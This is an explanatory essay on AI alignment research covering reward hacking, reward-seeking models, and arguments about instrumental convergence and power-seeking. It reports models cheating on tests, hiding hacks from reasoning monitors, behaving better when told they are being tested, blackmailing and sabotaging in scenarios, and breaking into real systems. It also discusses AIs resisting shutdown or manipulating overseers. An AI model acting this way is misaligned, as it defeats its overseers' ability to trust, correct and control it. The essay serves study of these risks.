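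In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI that had learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. The AI found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, and its boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players. This kind of behavior is called reward hacking, and it is a simple case of Goodhart's law.

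*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right.

A quick way to tell the two failures apart is to score the bad behaviour by the original measure. Circling in the lagoon scores very well, so the measure was wrong and the developers need a better one. Running past the coin earns nothing, so the measure was fine, but the training levels gave the agent no way to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". The remedy is to add levels where the coin is in other places. Contraception resembles the coin case because it scores very badly on reproductive success, the measure by which evolution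 shaped humans.

Neither example demonstrates mesa-optimization. The agent that ran past the coin may have had no internal goal, only a learned tendency to move right.

### Siding with the grader

Moving the coin works because it separates the intended goal from the accidental one. Some accidental goals are very hard to separate from the intended goal, and the most important of these is pleasing the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. If the grader rewards honest work, such a model works honestly rather than cheating, and it scores well on every new task the developers add.

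Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research tested for reward-seeking by varying the information a model was given about its grader. They used checkpoints, which are versions saved at different stages of training, of OpenAI's o3 model. The training run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

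| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards only finishing the task changed little. The model became far more honest after seeing documents about a grader that rewards honesty, even though those documents also described a leadership that wanted the task finished.

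Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or think it is a test. Højmark and colleagues show examples of this, including a model that decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that choice.

To test whether later checkpoints simply learn better from documents, the researchers repeated the experiment with trivial coding-style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks, and with different pairs of authorities. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or developers rose during training. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so better learning from documents is unlikely to explain the whole trend. In a separate test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b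 that had learned to reward-hack shifted toward the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning *can* make a model more reward-seeking, but weaker evidence of how often it does. The upward trend comes from one training run and was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and OpenAI's customers never used these checkpoints. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), LessWrong user vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking.

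### Why variety might make it worse

More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely, even though more varied levels would fix the agent that ran past the coin. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

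Invented numbers make the mechanism easier to see. Suppose training consists of 200 updates, and each update multiplies by 1.1 the strength of every strategy that would have earned the reward. In each environment some narrow habit works, but it is useless in the others. Working out what the grader wants is a strategy that works everywhere, but it starts out a million times weaker than any of the habits. Over 200 updates it grows by a factor of 190 million. How much a habit grows depends on how many of the updates come from its own environment:

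| Environments | Updates in each | Growth of each habit | Grader strategy at the end, compared with a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 190 million times | 1 million times weaker |
| 2 | 100 | 14,000 times | 73 times weaker |
| 4 | 50 | 117 times | 1.6 times stronger |
| 10 | 20 | 6.7 times | 28 times stronger |

But doing what the developers intended also earns the reward on every task, as long as the grader scores correctly, so training on a variety of tasks helps both strategies equally. The grader's mistakes give reward-seeking its advantage, because on a badly graded task only reward-seeking earns the reward.

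Suppose the intended strategy starts 100 times stronger than reward-seeking. If the grader is wrong in 10 of the 200 updates, reward-seeking gains a factor of 2.6 and stays far behind. If the grader is wrong in 50, reward-seeking gains a factor of 117 and overtakes the intended strategy. Real training is far messier, but the arithmetic suggests intervening on the accuracy of the grading and on the tendencies a model already has when reinforcement learning begins.

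### Cheating that goes unmentioned

Developers can try to improve the grading by adding a monitor that detects cheating and subtracts points for it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

In one training run at Google, for example, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see what a model is doing. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not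 mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent at the end. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small and was not part of the training of Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses it to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

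Hu and colleagues propose instead that when the monitor detects a hack, the training algorithm store what the model learns from it in a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete afterward. In their experiments, this also removed some hacks that the monitor had missed, though they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

Measured rates of cheating have recently fallen. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier ones. It's unclear how much of this is real improvement. Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a chance to cheat. The model cheated about 10 percent of the time on average,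 compared with about 30 percent for the next best model.

On one task where the model did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the rate of cheating dropped from 34 percent to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 percent to 53. The result covers a single task and comes from a couple of days' work, which peralice calls very tentative. Still, if a model cheats less when it believes it is being tested, a low rate in tests is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

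### Training that spreads good conduct

Developers can also intervene on the tendencies a model has before reinforcement learning, and the evidence for this approach is more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of Anthropic's own models. In three fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so 22 percent of the time on average.

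The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. Then they used transcripts in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of its values, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. A larger set of these transcripts lowered it to about 1 percent.

Training on a set of conversations 28 times smaller, in which the AI faced no temptation, matched that last result. In each conversation, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

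The advice conversations also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. Training on the tempting scenarios themselves did this less reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent.

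The researchers now mostly blame the original failure on a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from reading, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and acted as AIs in science fiction often do. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. They had also considered bad rewards as the cause, but the models' behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. So imitation can also give a model a goal that nobody chose, without any reward for it.

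### How good is the comparison with evolution?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued, most fully in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Natural selection acts on genes, which specify a brain's learning machinery and some basic drives. A person's values form over a lifetime of experience, and selection can't adjust them along the way. AI training repeatedly and directly adjusts the parameters that produce behaviour, so the closest human parallel, if there is one, is growing up.

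People who use contraception grew up in a world that had it and learned from experiences their ancestors never had, so their behaviour shows that different training produces different results. The usual account wrongly treats humanity as a single mind that was trained in the ancestral environment and then failed in the modern one.

Evolution also had no supervisor to notice that early humans were developing the wrong goals and change how they were raised. AI developers, by contrast, choose the training data, test a model at many stages, and retrain it when they dislike what they find. Kutasov and colleagues carried out this whole cycle fairly successfully.

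Defenders of the analogy can correctly reply that it only has to show that strong selection for a measure can produce a mind that doesn't care about the measure. But the agent that ran past the coin shows the same thing with actual AI training, so evolution adds little more than a vivid illustration. It gives no usable estimate of how likely a wrong goal is, or how far from the intended one it would be.

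The reply is stronger on inspection. Developers can correct only what they can detect, and an AI system, unlike organisms under natural selection, may know it is being observed. In 2026 several of Anthropic's models broke into real companies' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic concedes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour. Pope is right that supervision makes AI training different from evolution, but how much it protects depends on how good it is, and the record so far is mixed.

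### Scores and squiggles

In the cases researchers have been able to study, training that went wrong has usually produced motivations closely tied to the training itself. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the safety organization Redwood Research, uses the term *fitness-seeking* for a family of motivations to do well in training and evaluation. It lists behaviour that is now routine, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, training on the test set and playing down problems. It adds that this misalignment is still somewhat incoherent, so even "pursuing scores" may make current systems sound more single-minded than they are.

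There is also a theoretical reason to expect an AI to want high scores rather than squiggles. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. An AI that wanted squiggles would get high scores only if it worked out, on each task, that a high score now would help it make squiggles later. An AI that wants high scores can skip that step. But the step might take a very capable system almost no effort, so the argument suggests that squiggles are less likely but doesn't rule them out.

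The experiments can't rule out arbitrary, alien goals. Højmark and colleagues note that their method doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective. But nobody has needed such a goal to explain the misbehaviour observed so far. Pursuit of scores accounts for much of it, and imitation of fictional AIs for some of the rest.

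A score-seeking AI is easier to manage than a squiggle maximizer while people control the scoring, because it does what they reward. When they can't judge the work, it will produce whatever looks right to them, and if there is no grader, nothing ties its behaviour to what anyone intended. Reward hacking may also lead to other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to hack their coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom report some of the same effect in a follow-up at the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Højmark and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the process that assigns its reward.

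## Why agents with different goals might all seek power

An AI that wants high scores and an AI that wants squiggles could both have a reason to take over the computers they run on and keep people from switching them off. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Money is a familiar example of such a means, since most people want it for the sake of other things. If the claim is true, people can predict some of what an AI will do without knowing its final goals. That would be very useful, because nobody can yet reliably work out a trained system's goals by inspecting its parameters.

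### Drives and convergent means

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, act rationally, protect their goals from modification, keep their measure of success from being corrupted, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) quotes Omohundro's opening example, a chess-playing robot. Omohundro expected that, without special precautions by its designers, the robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources at other people's expense, even though nobody had programmed it to. He attributed this behavior to "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems".

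He called these tendencies drives. Bostrom, who developed the idea in his 2012 paper, thought the word wrongly suggested an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want from life, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He wrote instead of convergent instrumental values, which would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and situations. He named five, and he gave exceptions to all of them:

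| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent can work toward its goal only while it exists | A copy can do the work |
| Keeping the same goals | An agent that later wants something else will stop working toward what it wants now | Others will trust the agent only if it visibly adopts a new goal, such as keeping its promises |
| Better reasoning | Better decisions | Good advice is available, or thinking costs too much |
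| Better technology | More output from the same inputs | Development costs more than the agent would gain |
| Resources | Matter and energy can become almost anything | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to get |

Exceptions to power-seeking are common in nature. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

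Bostrom expected a superintelligence to acquire almost unlimited resources if it had no rivals and could build self-replicating space probes. After the first probe, expansion would take almost no further effort. Even an agent that cared about only one planet could then use resources from other star systems to build defences around it. Without such technology, he added, an agent may often find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort. People tend to leave out this part of the thesis and quote only the benefits of acquiring resources, though it was there from the start.

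### Carlsmith's six premises

Instrumental convergence doesn't lead to a catastrophe by itself. The fullest attempt to say what else has to be true is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. His argument has six premises about the world by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people.
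2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
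6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. (The figure of about 10 percent that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from covers only premises 3 to 6.)

Premises 3 and 4 depend on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. This misaligned behavior could be quite harmful, but the harm is local. The system would be seeking power, which is a different kind of problem, if it broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better or stopped engineers from disconnecting it. Carlsmith hypothesizes that if a capable system makes plans in pursuit of a bad objective, people should expect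 it to seek power in unintended ways too, unless there is some special reason why it wouldn't.

Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could be false. The grid system might plan cleverly on behalf of one town and never consider taking control of anything. Training could produce such a system, since developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they see. He suspects this is hard to get right, because the system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, yet consistently ignore this.

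Another objection is that plenty of intelligent people show no interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this has a lot to do with how much effort and sacrifice it would take them to get it. Hardly anyone devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. He still lists this part of the argument among those where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

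### A theorem about most goals

Carlsmith's basic reason for the hypothesis is that power is "almost by definition" useful for achieving objectives. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaces this intuition with a definition and a proof.

In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, rather like a piece on a game board. A reward function R gives every state a number. The agent follows an *optimal policy*, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much total reward as possible, with each step's reward counting for γ (gamma) times as much as the one before. Let V(R, s, γ) be the total that the best policy collects starting from state s. The power of that state is then:

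Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over many possible reward functions, so power measures how well an agent could do from s across a range of goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front converts a total over all future steps into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can move to either of two permanent states, it picks the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With k permanent states to choose from, its power is k/(k + 1).

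The theorem is about "most" reward functions in a special sense, based on counting the ways to reassign a reward function's rewards among the states. Some reassignments favour option A and others favour option B. If everything the agent can reach through B has a counterpart that it can reach through A, then swapping the rewards of B's states with those of their counterparts turns any reassignment that favours B into one that favours A. At least as many reassignments therefore favour A as favour B, whatever the original reward function. If A also leads to an extra outcome that could be the best, then for some reward functions, more reassignments favour A than B.

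Shutdown is optimal for relatively few reward functions because these models usually represent it as a single state that the agent can't leave. In *Pac-Man*, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, but a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other situations. If the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, escaping is better under most reward functions, although few of them have anything to do with the game's normal scoring.

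Turner and colleagues note several limits to this result. Their agents see the whole state of the world and act optimally, which trained systems rarely do. The share of reward functions that favor seeking power isn't the probability that a real system will seek it, since developers usually try to specify a good reward function. The proof also doesn't establish when an agent's power comes at other agents' expense.

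The claim that optimal policies seek power is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues constructed a case where one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the move toward more power is best only a third of the time, because for most goals it is a detour. Similarly, a road to three towns leaves more destinations open than a shortcut to two of them, but the shortcut is better whenever the best town is one of the two.

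### Counting the ways of being switched off

A case with four outcomes shows why the result holds. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among the other three. Nobody knows the agent's goals, so we treat all 24 possible rankings of the outcomes as equally likely. Each outcome ranks first in six rankings, so staying on is best in 18 of the 24.

Now suppose that the designers give the agent a choice of ways to be off. It can end up in any of nine sealed-off computers, in each of which it counts a different flock of sheep forever. There are now 12 outcomes, each equally likely to come top, and nine of them are forms of shutdown:

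| Ways of being off | Power when off | Power when on | Shutting down is best in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 case in 4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3 cases in 6 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 3/4 | 9 cases in 12 |

The philosopher David Thorstad builds an objection on this pattern in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem that favoured staying on now favours going to Dreamland.

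Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then the threat is easy to remove, because designers only have to tell their AI systems about Dreamland. Or they could object that no sensible agent would care which flock of sheep it counts, so the nine outcomes are really one. Thorstad is very sympathetic to that answer, but it means giving up on counting outcomes. If nine outcomes can really be one, we can't conclude much from a model representing shutdown as a single state.

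The objection is right about the numbers. Whether shutdown is best in a quarter of cases or three quarters depends on how someone chose to divide up the outcomes, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one division over another. The objection does less damage to the underlying intuition. An agent that stays on can usually bring about outcomes that differ in ways many agents would care about, such as how many paperclips exist, whereas hardly any would care about the differences between flocks of imaginary sheep. But that is an assumption about what agents are likely to want, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to need such an assumption.

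### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's broader complaint is that people use the name "instrumental convergence" for three claims of very different strength:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

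Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would likely pursue certain things, from Goal Realization, the claim that those things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. He connects the two claims only with the word "implying". Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even people who do rob banks rarely want to rule the world. Carlsmith's argument needs the stronger claim of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would likely pursue such things to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad thinks Turner's theorem doesn't come close to supporting it.

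Dreamland is one of his three challenges to the theorem, the problem he calls *threat durability*. Another is *premise shifting*: the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown, which helps explain why an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try in the first place. This objection is a little too strong, since an agent that won't let anyone switch it off has already taken some power from people. But getting from there to disempowering everyone takes another argument, and Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

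The most important challenge is what Thorstad calls *motivational inertness*. An agent acts on the values it has, so how it would act if someone shuffled them doesn't affect what it does. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. By the arithmetic of the shutdown example, three quarters of the ways of shuffling those values favour a crime. Adding more possible crimes would increase that share without making him more dangerous.

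Thorstad is right that counting shuffled goals doesn't show how likely any of them is. The best response is to count more selectively. In a 2023 result that Clark summarizes, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals that fit an agent's training and argued that an agent with such a goal would likely avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to how developers make AI systems. But many goals fit any given training, as with the agent that ran past the coin, and the argument still needs evidence about which of them training tends to produce.

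Thorstad also considers the less formal argument that AI systems will probably be misaligned, so they will probably seek power. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or that values something else enough to outweigh that harm.

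He doubts that training mistakes will be that large, partly because, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue, language models understand what people mean. OpenAI's GPT-4o said no when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. This is weak evidence, because a right answer to an easy question doesn't show how the model would act on a long task with real opportunities. Still, the distinction between degrees of misalignment is sound, and anyone who concludes that imperfect alignment would be catastrophic needs to justify that step.

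### Biases but not guarantees

Thorstad mostly doubts that an AI's goals would resemble a random draw. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are completely unknown, and uses decision theory to work out which choices those desires are likely to favour.

Gallow first distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take time and he might fail. The same distinction changes the shutdown example. If the agent assigns each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1, staying on is best in 75 percent of cases when resisting shutdown has no downside. If resisting reduces the value of staying on by 0.25, the figure drops to 50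 percent, and if it reduces the value by 0.5, the figure is only 27 percent.

Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. In the original example, the chance of favouring staying on was 3 in 4 because the agent could then choose among three outcomes. If staying on instead led to one of the three at random, the agent would compare shutdown with their average and be equally likely to prefer either. The agent's original reason to stay on therefore came entirely from the ability to choose later.

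Where there are later choices, Gallow does find a bias toward having more of them. He also finds a bias toward keeping the same desires. Suppose that Sia can either keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose the first prize. Because Sia may also care directly about whether its desires change, there are three results to compare. It can keep its desires and get the first prize, keep them and get the second, or change them and get the first. Two of the three require keeping its desires, so if its desires are random, Sia will favour keeping them in two cases out of three.

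Sia is also biased towards actions that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia has about a 38 percent chance of choosing the most predictable of three actions and a 29 percent chance of choosing the least predictable. This bias isn't on Bostrom's list, and it may count against some items that are, such as improving one's own mind, because Sia can't easily predict what it would do with a much better mind.

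Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, better reasoning, technology or resources. In his most striking example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so, all else being equal, random desires favour playing. The game shows that a bias toward more choices doesn't always favour survival. But the example is contrived, because taking a safe option seldom leaves an agent with nothing more to decide. An agent ordinarily has to survive to make later choices, so the bias would usually favour survival too.

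None of this makes any particular action likely. Gallow points out that people who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but they are still unlikely to pick 500,000,000. Similarly, a superintelligence could be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do either. Extermination might also leave it with fewer choices later, since dealing with other agents tends to require decisions.

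Some philosophers go further than Gallow. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This would remove goal preservation from Bostrom's list, the item Gallow finds most plausible. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether existing accounts are adequate.

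### A precise sense in which power is convergent

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney gives the most careful reply to the sceptics, a partial defence of the claim that power is a convergent goal. He responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He agrees with them that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof of the claim, and he tries to give one that makes fewer assumptions than Turner's.

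Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a number of possible outcomes. Each strategy gives a *lottery*, a list of the probabilities of those outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. His "random agent" maximizes expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and its values come from a process that favours no outcome in advance, rules nothing out and makes the agent care about something. He gives four definitions of a wider range and proves how such an agent would choose under each:

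| A gives more power than B if ... | A random agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | More than half the time |
| A can vary each of B's lotteries slightly in every direction | Practically always |
| A offers a relabelled copy of everything B does, and others | At least half the time |
| A can vary a relabelled copy of each of B's lotteries slightly in every direction | More than half the time |

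The relabelling is the same device that Turner and colleagues use.

Gallow anticipated an objection to such results. If power means an ability that an agent can have without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody predicts that superintelligent robots will carry those everywhere. Tarsney answers that his results also apply to power that requires a sacrifice. If A is better than B for an agent, the agent will also give something up, or accept some risk of a bad outcome, to get A. How much it will sacrifice or risk depends on its values.

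His definition without relabelling also gives a partial answer to Dreamland. If an agent that stays on can still shut itself down later, staying on keeps all nine kinds of shutdown available and adds three other outcomes. Staying on is then strictly better in three cases out of 12 and equally good in the other nine. An agent that settles ties by tossing a coin stays on 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent if there is only one way of being off. So splitting up shutdown weakens the result but no longer reverses it. This answer is fragile, though, because even a tiny penalty for waiting would make the agent shut down at once in all nine tied cases.

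Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent will do. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four, for example, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6.

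An agent that is easy to please, and values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, should rule out the bad one. Its expected value is then 1, compared with 5/6 if it boosts one of the good outcomes instead. An agent that is hard to please, and values only one outcome at 1, should boost that outcome, because this gives it 1/2 while ruling out another outcome gives it only 1/3. We can't say which option gives "more power" without some idea of which kind of agent is choosing. Real decisions are often like this, because most actions open some possibilities and close others.

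The exception is an agent that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would prefer that to most of the alternatives, so its particular goals matter much less, though they still affect how much it would risk. Suppose an agent values the best conceivable outcome at 1, the worst at 0, and nearly absolute power at 0.999. If it values its present prospects at 0.75, it should accept up to about a 25 percent chance of the worst outcome to get that power, but if it values them at 0.99, it should accept less than a 1 percent chance.

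Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts a lot about an AI that could take over the world but rather little about one that operates among many others of similar strength. Even nearly absolute power need not come at anyone else's expense. In his example, friends ordering pizza are all so meek that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, more power for one usually means less for another, but he leaves the details to future work.

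### An agent that people can overrule

Clark replies to Gallow with an argument that doesn't require guessing how goals are distributed. Most goals take time to achieve, and people who can change an AI's goal or switch it off may do so before it finishes. Either would make the AI less likely to achieve its current goal. The AI can therefore benefit from making people less likely to intervene, whether its goal is to win at chess or to calculate pi.

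Even some benevolent goals could give an AI reason to seek power. An AI that correctly valued human welfare would have no reason to kill everyone, but it might still manipulate the few people who can overrule it. If its goal adds up everyone's welfare, harming 1,000 overseers in a population of eight billion affects only one person in eight million, and a small improvement for everyone else could outweigh that harm.

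The argument depends on a strong assumption, which Clark states openly. The AI must regard its goal as settled and its own judgement as good enough that being overruled would never correct a mistake. An AI that is unsure what it should be doing, and expects people to know better, has a reason to keep the veto in place. Designers can therefore use the argument to identify what they would have to change. Clark also concedes to Gallow that we can't predict what an AI will do from an incentive whose size we don't know. If every way of weakening the veto would set back the AI's goal more than it would help, the AI will put up with being overruled.

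How strong an agent's incentive to seek power is also depends on what else it values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which often seek power without trying to destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they give at least a modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They conclude that AI systems might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. The same could be true of companies, which need money and influence for almost anything they do. But a modest weight on others' welfare may not restrain an agent that becomes so powerful that it could gain a great deal by ignoring it.

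### What survives on each side

Defenders of the power-seeking argument can still claim that more options and less interference are useful for a very wide range of goals. An agent that plans ahead and can get them without giving up much has a reason to do so, unless something else it values counts against it. The prospect of near-absolute power strengthens that reason for almost any goal. Nobody in this debate has refuted these claims, and they are enough to make it unsafe to assume that a capable AI with a harmless-sounding goal will be harmless.

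Sceptics have shown that the usefulness of power for many goals doesn't make catastrophe the default. The share of imaginable goals that favour avoiding shutdown isn't the probability that a real AI will resist shutdown, and that share can change with how someone describes the outcomes. An agent may also decline to pursue something useful because of its drawbacks, or acquire only a little of it.

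Carlsmith's third and fourth premises therefore can't rest on instrumental convergence alone. They also need evidence about the goals that training produces and the opportunities that people give AI systems. Tests in which a system has a real chance to resist shutdown provide more direct evidence about both than another theorem would. His fifth premise, that the problem grows until humanity has lost power, depends heavily on how close any AI gets to near-absolute power. An AI would get closer if it were easy to copy and defences were weak, but rivals of similar strength would keep it further away.

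## How often AI systems seek resources or resist shutdown in tests

Researchers have tested language models in many situations where the models could avoid being switched off or take resources meant for someone else. The published rates of such behavior range from 0 to more than 90 percent, mostly because researchers counted different things and set up their tests differently.

### What makes the results hard to read

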